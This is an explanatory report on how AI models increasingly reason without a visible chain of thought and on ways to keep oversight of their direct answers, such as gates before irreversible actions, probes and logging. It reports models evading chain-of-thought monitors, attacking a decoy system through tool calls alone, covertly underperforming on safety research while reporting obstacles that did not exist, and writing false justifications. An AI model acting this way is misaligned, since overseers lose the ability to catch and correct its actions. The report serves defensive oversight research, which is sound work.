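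The separate, rough estimate in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* supports the same conclusion. Astra scored at least 98 percent on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to show where its success rate drops. The short-answer benchmarks alone gave a horizon of 150 minutes. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This cut the estimate to about 19 minutes (range 8 minutes to an hour). Leaving out the benchmarks on which Astra's scores barely varied gave 9.2 minutes.

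When a reader questioned the imaginary benchmarks, the researchers replied that Astra already fails many shorter puzzles, so it would very likely fail much longer ones. They admitted that the method was not "super principled". Their best guess for Astra's horizon is 15 to 40 minutes. In earlier work, they expected horizons to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

The table gives some of their results for Astra and GPT-5.5, an older model whose horizon they put at 3.0 minutes. The comparison is slightly uneven because they gave Astra a different prompt and only one attempt at each question.

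| Task, with no chain of thought | GPT-5.5 (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Turning an instruction into a computer command | 77 | 85 |
| Graduate-level science | 64 | 89 |
| Chains of lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| Abstract pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1 | 55 |

The lookup result is the most relevant to the necessity argument. Each lookup depends on the result of the previous one, and Astra followed chains of up to ten without making an error or writing down a step. Performance on single commands improved much less, because GPT-5.5 could already write most of them directly. Even before Astra, then, a model could delete a backup without written reasoning. Astra can do more deduction before issuing the command and still leave no record of that deduction.

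Astra's abilities are uneven, however. Among the 16 benchmarks that still give a usable estimate, horizons ranged from 15 seconds for one kind of arithmetic puzzle to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in a record of actions. The median was only two to three minutes, which understates Astra's ability because it leaves out the tests Astra has mastered. Still, a half-hour horizon in mathematics clearly doesn't carry over to every kind of work.

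Readers of the post disagreed about what such a horizon would allow. One argued that a person can consider escaping and look for harmless-looking first steps in even four minutes, and that a model could repeat this throughout a long task. Another thought that 15 to 60 minutes was too short for real long-term planning or for getting past good monitors, if the companies were competent, but still found the trend extremely concerning.

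### What monitors found in Astra's reasoning

OpenAI tested how well monitors could judge Astra's behaviour when they saw only its chain of thought, only its actions and answers, or everything. The score combines the share of real cases a monitor catches with the share of innocent ones it clears, so a monitor can't score well by flagging every case.

Astra's chains of thought gave monitors less evidence than GPT-5.6 Sol's, mainly because Astra's are shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length, but it remained in tests of destructive actions and of health questions that included a patient's opinion. In those cases, the added information shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason.

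The difference was especially large at medium effort, where Astra's chains of thought were much shorter than Sol's and its scores were lower on almost every test. A company that switched its agents from Sol to Astra at the same effort level would therefore have given OpenAI's monitors less reasoning to read.

Monitors that saw everything generally did worse with Astra than with Sol, while action-only monitors did better. In two of the tests, action-only monitors did better because Astra's answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. Some of the other gains came from a monitor misjudging Sol. Monitors that could read the chain of thought still did substantially better overall than action-only monitors.

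Astra also evaded monitoring more often than Sol when OpenAI told both models to try.

In another test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system in an isolated environment, which it seldom did unprompted. In runs where the prompt mentioned a chain-of-thought monitor, some successful attacks consisted only of tool calls, with no written reasoning, even at the highest effort levels. A high effort setting therefore did not guarantee a chain of thought in the cases where an overseer would most want one. A monitor that also saw the tool calls caught every attack.

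OpenAI asked Astra to solve mathematics problems secretly while it did ordinary programming work. The problems took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so it needed a chain of thought. Astra solved them, but a monitor with access to the full record always detected the hidden work. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't disguise complex reasoning as unrelated text.

The monitor in that test was set up to look for irrelevant mathematics, which made detection easier. A model can also need written reasoning for a harmful task without needing to write down the harmful part.

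OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the worrying results come largely from tests that pushed the model to evade its monitors, and adds that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This is encouraging, but fewer flags are weaker evidence of better behaviour when the model also writes less that a monitor could flag.

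Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes OpenAI's account of a later case from its own research, in which Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. In most of these sessions, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to do worse, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. OpenAI then gave Astra matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as work on capabilities. Astra completed about 10 percent of the items on a hidden checklist under the safety description and about 16 percent under the capabilities description.

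Marcus Williams, a researcher at OpenAI, said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thinks a simpler explanation is that the model treats the tasks as suspect but avoids explicitly refusing them. People discovered the underperformance from the quality of the work, as they would have had to if the model had answered directly.

More reasoning text doesn't always help a monitor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a simulation in which AISI used the newer GPT-6.2 Astra to check GPT-6 Astra's work. The monitor missed 19 percent of violations when it had only the record of actions, and 51 percent when it also had the full chain of thought. OpenAI didn't publish the number of records or explain why the monitor did worse. AISI warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. A convincing justification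 could also have led the monitor to accept an action it would otherwise have flagged.

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, continues the trend. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in some tests it is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring, though monitors that also see its actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

### From little control to much more

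Six months before Astra, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. The paper is about controllability, meaning how well a model can change its reasoning text on request. A model that can't do this probably can't hide incriminating thoughts either.

The test, called CoT-Control, pairs more than 13,000 benchmark problems with instructions about the chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The score is the share of chains that comply. In March 2026, OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models, and no current frontier model scored above 15.4 percent. Models often wrote that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it.

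Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell with longer reasoning and with reinforcement learning. In one small open model, the score dropped by more than a factor of ten during training. A developer could have concluded that the training behind reasoning models also helped keep their reasoning honest.

By September, that conclusion no longer held for OpenAI's newest model. Long chains are harder to control, so OpenAI compared chains of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens:

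| Model | Chains that followed the instruction (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9 |

AISI found the same change with its own test, in which Astra complied 93 percent of the time and Sol 48 percent. Astra's control also increased during reinforcement learning, the opposite of what OpenAI had reported in March. In both sets of tests, control still weakened over longer stretches of reasoning.

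One example shows how a model's control over its chain of thought relates to its ability to answer without one. OpenAI asked three models a trivia question and told them to think about anything else in the chain of thought. The two older models named a likely answer there anyway. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near the window, then answered correctly. It didn't need the chain of thought to find the answer, so it could write about anything there. This would be much harder on a problem that requires written steps.

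Following an instruction about letter case is very different from concealing a motive. OpenAI said in March that an ideal test would use models with harmful goals of their own and check whether they could control their reasoning to avoid detection. CoT-Control instead tests whether models follow instructions about their reasoning, which is more practical but could overestimate or underestimate the real risk.

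### Where the changes come from

In November, OpenAI looked for causes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined four parts of model development and their effects on no-CoT capability and controllability:

| Part of development | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Lower perplexity improves reasoning without a chain of thought |
| Architecture | Some changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought |
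| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over the chain of thought |
| Model-generated data | Can increase control over the chain of thought |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.5 at one position and 0.125 at the next, its perplexity over the two tokens is 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would score 1. Developers measure perplexity on the base model, which is the model after pretraining.

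Predicting text is a kind of direct answering, which probably explains part of the link. If a document contains "17 × 24 =", the model has to predict the product without writing out any intermediate steps. A model that gets better at such predictions is learning to work out more between one token and the next.

The LessWrong user draganover makes the same connection in the December 2026 post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, which collects evidence that lower base-model perplexity correlates strongly with higher no-CoT capability in the finished models. In the post, draganover calls on all the leading companies to publish this relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done.

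Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that OpenAI's published figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3 and was large by GPT-6.2. This timing fits Astra's jump. If perplexity is the main driver of no-CoT capability, OpenAI's models should have gained little of that capability during the plateau and a great deal after it.

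But the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on. Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies because their models differ in training data and in how they divide text into tokens. A correlation across finished models can't isolate one cause, because newer models often differ in several ways at once.

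OpenAI calls no-CoT capability and controllability imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model may still habitually write out reasoning that it could do without writing, and a model that can control its chain of thought won't necessarily use that control to deceive. According to Inc. Russia, models with more control were no better at evading monitors in some of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI nevertheless takes the two proxies together as a sign that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

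### The dispute over Astra

OpenAI and its critics agree that Astra can do more without written reasoning, but disagree about how much of this resulted from design decisions. A developer can reverse a design decision. If the cause is general capability, however, every company will face the same problem as its models improve.

In the system card, OpenAI largely favours capability as the explanation for Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. It is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it, and quite confident that architecture changes do not explain the increase. It found that control had risen along with capability without a chain of thought, and was still investigating why.

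Critics point to recurrent depth, also called looping, in which a model runs some of its layers more than once before writing each token. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* explains that a model with 100 layers looped twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers while needing less memory.

Looping also raises the limit that the necessity argument relies on, because the model can take more dependent steps before it has to write one down. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to estimate this limit from a model's architecture, and the group wants companies to share such information. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who wrote that OpenAI's reported use of recurrent depth "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to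 date".

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused" and said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, looping alone seems unlikely to have made the mathematics horizon almost nine times as long. But AISI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, not GPT-4. If Sol was much shallower than GPT-4, depth could have more than doubled from Sol to Astra. It is also unclear how much an extra layer adds to a time horizon.

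OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes improve a model's reasoning without a written chain of thought. This does not contradict the system card, which ruled out architecture only as an explanation for greater control. But OpenAI also reports that this reasoning ability and control rose together in Astra, so a change to the architecture could have affected control indirectly.

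Reinforcement learning is the best-supported explanation for the change in control, since control rose during that stage of Astra's training and the November study found that such training can increase it. The evidence points more towards pretraining and architecture as explanations for no-CoT capability. These explanations are compatible, and outsiders can't separate them without details of how OpenAI built the model.

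The dispute became bitter in October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had led the paper setting out the necessity argument. In an open letter, the three wrote that companies relying on monitorability should not pursue developments that reduce it further. Korbak believes that raising such concerns led to the dismissal. OpenAI says the researchers mishandled sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with speaking out. The researchers reject that account. Understanding AI reports that many safety advocates worry less about Astra's modest looping than about future models that might loop far more.

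### More work fits in a direct answer

As hybrid models become more capable without a chain of thought, more queries shift from extended thinking to direct answering. In the earlier AdaptThink example, training favoured thinking on the hard query because the model got it right only 60 percent of the time when it answered directly. If a later model could answer the same query directly with 90 percent accuracy, the same reward would favour a direct answer, and the chain of thought would disappear.

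The queries that cross this boundary may have large consequences. For example, suppose an insurance claim takes a person 20 minutes to check against the policy. A model with a three-minute horizon would usually have to write out the comparison to get it right. A model with a 30-minute horizon might deny the claim without writing out the comparison, and be right often enough for its developer to call the task easy. This example is hypothetical. Nobody has measured these horizons on insurance claims, and results on puzzles show that they vary considerably between tasks.

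Agents can also do jobs much longer than their time horizon in direct-answer mode. Each tool call returns new text, which the model can use like its own notes. An agent could check a policy, look up past claims and issue a denial in three separate requests, each simple enough to need no thinking. An action-only monitor would see every intermediate result, but not why the agent went from one to the next.

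Companies also have a financial reason to use models that write less reasoning. Inc. Russia describes OpenAI's earlier finding that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computation, which becomes expensive for a company that handles millions of requests.

Customers can't turn off Astra's reasoning, but the model can leave its chain of thought empty. OpenAI says it will not accept further losses of monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It doesn't specify that limit in the system card.

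## Ways to keep oversight of direct answers

### Requiring thinking before a risky action

The simplest way to get a chain of thought for a risky action is to make the model think before it acts. How firmly an organisation can require this depends on the model. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can open the thinking block, write its first word and let the model continue. AdaptThink used this method during training. Customers of recent Claude models can only make thinking more likely, through effort levels and prompts.

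Software around the model can enforce a stricter rule. To delete a file, an agent writes a command that other software carries out. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes guardrails that intercept each command before it runs and either let it pass, block it, or send the agent feedback and let it try again. If the agent runs out of attempts, the command stays blocked and a person receives the full history. These guardrails check for faults such as a missing user ID, but a similar rule could check whether the agent thought before writing the command. The table applies such a rule to the hypothetical agent that deleted the payroll backup.

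| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent issues the command to delete backup_old, with no thinking tokens. |
| 2 | The software finds the command on its list of irreversible actions and holds it. |
| 3 | The software removes the command from the conversation and repeats the request, with an instruction to consider what the folder contains and whether another copy exists. |
| 4 | The agent thinks, then issues the command again or looks for another copy. |
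| 5 | If the agent skips thinking again, the software alerts a person. |

Step 3 removes the command because a model that can read its own proposal might simply write a case for it.

The agent used 2,570 thinking tokens over its 40 requests, so the rule would have added only about 16 percent by requiring another 400 before the deletion. Deciding which commands need the rule is harder. *POLAR* (2026), a similar gate for irreversible actions, uses a hand-written list of which actions can be undone, which people have to extend for new sets of tools. Such a list also works badly for a tool that accepts any command, because the same tool can open a folder or erase it.

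According to *Thinking with forced tool choice*, from the software vendor Narrative, the company's API rejects any request that both asks for thinking and forces a tool call, because the model might otherwise stop reasoning without any sign in the response.

A model can satisfy a thinking requirement without reasoning, for example by writing only "This looks fine." Requiring a minimum length might only produce padding. A second model could check whether the text addresses the folder's contents and other copies. But customers of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google receive at most a summary of this text, so only the company running the model could check it in full.

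What the model thinks about also matters. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) trained small agents to write a separate safety check after their plan, covering risks such as irreversible effects and changes to permissions. The agent then acts, refuses or asks the user. Qwen2.5-7B refused 87 percent of harmful tasks in one benchmark with this check, compared with 59 percent with only a general thinking block.

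In a separate benchmark, the agent completed 84 percent of harmless tasks with the safety check and 94 percent without it. With the check, it also used about 50 percent more tokens per turn than the original model.

Agarwal and colleagues let each model decide when to write the safety check, so it wasn't guaranteed. After training, Qwen2.5-7B wrote one on 72 percent of turns, Phi-4 on 30.5 percent and Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 0.1 percent. Before training, the Qwen3 model had averaged 88 tokens of safety checks per turn on harmful tasks. A penalty on turns longer than 400 tokens may have contributed to this drop. The model's refusal rate rose from 86 to 89 percent, so its behaviour didn't get worse, but an overseer would have had almost no safety checks to read.

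### Choosing the mode by stakes

OpenAI has already used the risk of one kind of harm to choose between models in ChatGPT. In September 2025, it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that conversations showing signs of acute distress would go to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. It said this was because its reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and better resist adversarial prompts. Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing this routing message by message for sensitive and emotional topics. A router could also send requests involving payments or deletions to a reasoning model.

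A model that chooses its own mode would have to learn about stakes in training. Adding the cost of a wrong answer to AdaptThink's break-even rule makes thinking more likely on costly decisions, but only if thinking makes the model more accurate. A second term could represent the value of giving a monitor something to read. Training would then favour a direct answer when:

δ > c × (q − p) + m × h × (r₁ − r₀)

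As before, δ is the bonus for answering directly, c is the penalty for a mistake, and p and q are the chances of being right directly and with thinking. The new term is the chance m that the action is malicious or hijacked, times the harm h it would do, times how much better a monitor is at stopping it with a chain of thought (r₁) than without one (r₀). This formula is an illustration, not a published method.

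Suppose a model approves payments equally well in both modes, so q − p is zero. Let δ be 0.05, m be 0.001, r₁ be 0.9 and r₀ be 0.5. The right-hand side is then 0.0004 × h, so the model should think whenever a bad payment would do more than 125 times as much harm as an ordinary wrong answer.

Someone would have to supply those numbers. The developer controls the training but doesn't know how much a deletion would harm a particular customer, though the customer may. Neither has a good estimate of m, because nobody has detected the cases that matter.

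The customer can instead apply its estimates while the agent is running. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, describe software that does this for each tool call. It multiplies the estimated chance of error by the severity of the consequences, then compares the options:

cost of an option = share of the risk that remains × chance of error × severity + computing cost + cost of involving a person

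In the researchers' simulation, the remaining share is 100 percent if the action goes ahead at once, 42 percent after an automatic check, 15 percent after a trial run and 4 percent after human approval. The table applies these shares and the paper's other costs to three invented actions, each with a 20 percent chance of error.

| Action | Severity | Go ahead | Check first | Stronger option | Cheapest |
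|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search customer records | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.024 | None | Go ahead |
| Edit a record that staff can restore | 0.40 | 0.080 | 0.054 | Trial run, 0.045 | Trial run |
| Transfer money | 0.90 | 0.180 | 0.096 | Human approval, 0.061 | Human approval |

A system that considered only uncertainty would treat all three actions alike. In simulated tasks of 20 actions each, ranking actions by uncertainty left at least one seriously harmful error in 14.75 percent of tasks. CASEL reduced this to 7.02 percent with the same amount of computation. A simpler method, which ranked actions by the product of error and severity, reduced it to 5.82 percent but sent 12.6 percent of actions to a person, compared with 8.7 percent for CASEL.

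Most of the benefit came from trial runs and human approval. When the researchers allowed only automatic checks, the harmful share rose to 15.53 percent. If thinking again works like one of those checks, it would be a weak substitute for a person's approval before a large transfer. But the researchers assumed values for how well each option works instead of measuring them, so their results compare ways of allocating scrutiny and don't predict how much harm a real company would avoid.

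The operator rates each tool's severity by such things as whether it can change data or move money, and the software then adjusts the rating for the size of the action. When the researchers halved all the severity estimates, the harmful share rose to 18.8 percent. Such an underestimate could happen with the payroll backup, because a rating for the delete tool wouldn't reflect that the folder held the only copy.

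### Asking for reasons afterwards

An overseer can also ask the model why it acted. The model then reads the conversation, including its own action, and writes a reason, which can't have influenced the action because it was written afterward. The model might recover something about the original decision from its internal calculations, or infer a likely reason from the visible record, as an outsider would. The server agent could reply that it deleted backup_old because the name suggested an old copy, even if something else had led to the command.

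A model's answer can leave out an influence that the model has just acknowledged in its thinking text. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a monitor that reads only visible answers would miss 55.4 percent of the cases in which the thinking text acknowledges a misleading hint. In 11.8 percent of the cases where a hint influenced the answer, neither the thinking text nor the answer acknowledged it. These results give little reason to expect a full account when a model is asked a follow-up question, though the answers studied weren't replies to one.

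Some decisions are also easier to justify plausibly than others. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, trained small models to rely on hints containing the correct answer, then looked for mismatches between the reasoning and the answer. In mathematics, 79 percent of the responses that a hint changed contained a mismatch, compared with 4 percent of the others. On common-sense questions, the figures were 26 and 7 percent, because the model could often write reasonable support for the hinted answer. Decisions such as denying a claim or deleting a folder are more like common-sense questions, since several arguments could support them.

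Asking a model a yes-or-no question can reveal more than asking for its reasons. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". A model may deny a lie and still give "No" a higher probability than it would after an honest answer. The researchers measured how well the method worked with AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50 percent. The median was 91.3 percent on eight models that developers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, and it can detect a problem without identifying the cause.

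Another option is to rerun the decision in thinking mode. If the model reaches a different decision, a person should probably look at the case. If it reaches the same one, the new chain of thought may contain a good argument for it, but the original decision could still have had another cause. An agent that first denied an insurance claim because of the postcode might deny it again after finding a valid exclusion in the policy. Rerunning is therefore better for checking whether a decision is defensible than for finding out how the model made it. If an action is irreversible, the rerun has to happen before the software carries it out.

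An investigator can look for the cause by rerunning the original request in direct-answer mode with one thing changed. Ferreira and colleagues identified reliance on a hint by comparing each model's answers with and without it. Suppose the investigator in the server case finds a planted instruction in one of the files. If the agent deletes the folder in 18 of 20 reruns with the instruction and in 2 of 20 without it, the instruction very likely affected the decision. This conclusion doesn't depend on the model's explanation. However, the investigator needs the complete saved input and the same version of the model, and can test only the causes they think of.

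### Reading the model's activations

Monitors that check only a model's actions often miss the reasons for them, but whoever runs the model can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. They can use a probe, the kind of simple classifier Ri and colleagues used to predict refusals, to look for patterns in these numbers even when the model writes no chain of thought.

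Ferreira and colleagues tested probes on two models with one billion weights each, one that answered directly and one that reasoned first. The table gives the probes' AUROC for detecting answers that a hint had changed, on questions from outside the training set.

| Model | What the monitor reads | Mathematics (%) | Questions about social situations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | Answer | 87 | 67 |
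| Answers directly | Activations | 90 | 88 |
| Reasons first | Reasoning and answer | 89 | 64 |
| Reasons first | Activations | 91 | 76 |

On the social questions, the probe on the direct-answer model did much better than the monitor reading the other model's reasoning. This is encouraging for oversight of direct answers, but the models were tiny and the researchers had trained them to follow one kind of hint.

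Hollinsworth and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation FAR.AI, tested probes on much larger agents. They trained the probes on 152,980 conversations from the FIBS collection, labelled by whether the assistant knowingly said something false. They then gave agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, also told them to carry out a hidden second task. After each tool call, their software added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" The software filled in the replies "Yes" and "No" in turn, with no reasoning, and compared the probe's scores for the two.

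The best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7 percent on one set of tasks and 98.0 percent on another, compared with 97.7 and 97.6 percent for the strongest action-only text monitors. The gap was larger when the researchers allowed false alarms on only 1 percent of harmless steps. At that limit, for the largest Qwen3.5 model, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps from the start of the hidden task onwards than a text monitor built on Kimi K3. Probes also cost far less to run.

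For most of the models, the software removed earlier reasoning before the probe examined a step, so the probe didn't need that reasoning text. But the agents had reasoned while they worked, so this is weaker evidence about an agent that skips thinking entirely.

The probes are also meant to detect statements a model knows are false, so they would miss an honest mistake, such as an agent taking the payroll backup for an old copy. They can also miss falsehoods from a model with a trained persona. The researchers trained one model to promote a fictional cloud provider to business customers and to deny doing so. The probe flagged 94 percent of the model's false denials to business customers but only 2 percent of its denials when free users asked about the same goal, perhaps because its persona for free users didn't represent the goal as its own.

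False alarms limit how useful any probe can be. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 97.9 percent for a probe that detects falsification by agents. The probe caught 56.8 percent of the runs that contained falsification when it raised false alarms on 2 percent of neutral turns, and 18.9 percent when it raised them on 1 percent. *Telling FIBS* set the 1 percent threshold using the test runs, so a company that has to set it in advance might get worse results.

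*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) warns that probes also pick up accidental features of their training data, and that deception takes so many forms that a universal probe would be hard to build. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to solve this with more varied data, and their probes were still improving when the data ran out. Ferreira and colleagues add that training a model against a probe may teach the model to evade it.

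Customers of closed models can't use this method directly. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveyed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that none lets customers monitor activations through its API. A customer could instead run the agent's log through a downloadable model and probe that model, as *AgentDecept* did with logs from Gemini. But the probe would then be reading how the downloadable model responds to the text. *A False Average* (2026) suggests that this adds little when the log contains no reasoning. A probe on a monitor model reached 78 percent from the actions alone, compared with 73 percent for an ordinary action-only monitor. The probe reached 94 percent when it also had the reasoning.

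### Training for more informative reasoning

A developer can also train a model to write chains of thought that reveal more about what it does. *Monitorability Is Trainable*, published in October 2026, proposes a way to do this without labelled examples of misbehaviour or feedback from a monitor. The method uses mutual information to measure how much the chain of thought reveals about the output beyond what the prompt already reveals.

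During training, the model makes several attempts at the same prompt. For each attempt, the method calculates:

reward = [ln(probability of the output after its own chain of thought) − ln(average probability of that output after every chain in the group)] ÷ length of the output in tokens

Suppose an agent processes an insurance claim four times, and one attempt ends in a one-token denial. The denial has a probability of 0.8 after the chain of thought from that attempt, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.98. If the denial were equally likely after all four chains, the reward would be zero, because reading the chain would not help anyone predict the decision.

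The method focuses on the least informative chains, since a good average could hide useless ones. It also limits how much the output after a given chain can change. Without that limit, the model could use ordinary phrases with private meanings.

The researchers tested the method on models whose chains of thought had become less useful to a monitor, and on models without that problem. The table gives results from three of the tests.

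| Test and measure | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Programming: solutions that cheat | 86.3 | 26.6 |
| Programming: cheating that the monitor catches | 1.4 | 37.4 |
| Programming: other solutions that the monitor wrongly flags | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Customer support: defects that the model denies | 55.6 | 24.5 |
| Customer support: false denials that the monitor catches | 39.5 | 93.1 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests): monitor's accuracy in predicting safe behaviour | 60.5 | 70.2 |
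| HarmBench: probe's accuracy in predicting safe behaviour | 71.4 | 80.2 |

In the first test, the researchers had deliberately trained the model to cheat and hide the cheating. In the second, other training had taught the model to conceal product defects. The method made the remaining misbehaviour easier to catch, but it also changed how the model behaved. That change was welcome in these tests, but it means a developer can't yet use the method to expose a model's behaviour without also altering it.

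Another test is especially relevant to hybrid models because it started with a model trained to keep its reasoning short. That training had lowered the model's score for clear and complete reasoning on a science benchmark from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new method recovered 56 percent of the loss and kept 80 percent of the token savings. In some other tests, the chains of thought became much longer, about twice as long on a set of ethical questions. Longer chains cost more to generate, so developers have a stronger reason to let the model skip them.

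The method doesn't help when the model writes no reasoning. If all four attempts at the claim have empty thinking blocks, a given output has the same probability after each one, so every reward is zero. The reward also changes only how the model writes its chain of thought, so it can't improve an empty block. If a group contained both thinking and direct attempts, the method might in principle discourage empty blocks, but the researchers tested it on models that write their reasoning, not on models that can choose to skip it.

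The probe's improved accuracy on HarmBench doesn't settle the matter either, because that probe examined activations partway through a written chain of thought. A developer could use the method to improve the chains of thought a model writes, and add a separate rule that requires one before a risky action. It is an open question whether the reasoning produced under such a rule would be equally informative.

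### Testing and logging each mode

These measures don't show how safe a particular model's direct answers are, so a developer also has to test those answers and report the results separately. An overall failure rate can hide a large difference between direct answers and those given after thinking. Suppose a model thinks in 900 of 1,000 safety tests and fails 2 percent of them, then answers directly in the other 100 and fails 20 percent. Its overall failure rate is 3.8 percent. A customer's agent that answered 60 percent of similar cases directly would fail 12.8 percent of the time.

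If the model has a switch for thinking, a developer can run every test twice, once with thinking on and once with it off. With adaptive thinking, the developer may only be able to sort the results by whether the model thought. That comparison is less reliable because the model tends to answer directly on cases that are easy for it, so the two groups also differ in difficulty. Testers should report how often the model skipped thinking and repeat the tests at each effort level that customers can choose.

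Anthropic already tells customers to compare answer quality when they test prompts that change how often Claude thinks. Customers could also run the safety tests that matter for their own tools, such as checking whether an agent obeys an instruction planted in an invoice.

A log should record the mode separately for every action. For the deletion of backup_old, a useful entry would contain:

- the model's exact version and the effort level in force for that request
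- the number of thinking tokens, including zero
- the command, its result, and whether the software had classed it as irreversible
- the complete input, so that an investigator can rerun the decision

Most of this information is already available, including the token count. The drawbacks are mainly storage and privacy, since complete inputs may contain customers' personal data.

A customer's log can also be incomplete or altered. Anthropic and Google sign reasoning blocks so that their systems can check that a returned block is genuine. But a direct answer has no such block to sign, so someone could delete a block to make it look as though the model had skipped thinking. The provider's token count would expose the deletion, since the provider bills for thinking tokens even when the customer can't read them.

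People affected by a decision may not learn which mode produced it. Turley said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. The Decoder pointed out that the switch is obvious only to people who ask.

Regulators have mostly not addressed the oversight of direct answers. Ansari compared the thresholds for extra obligations in the EU's AI Act, a revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice. All three depend on how much computing power a developer used to train a model, not on how the model runs afterwards. A developer could therefore change how often a model thinks without changing whether it meets any of those thresholds.
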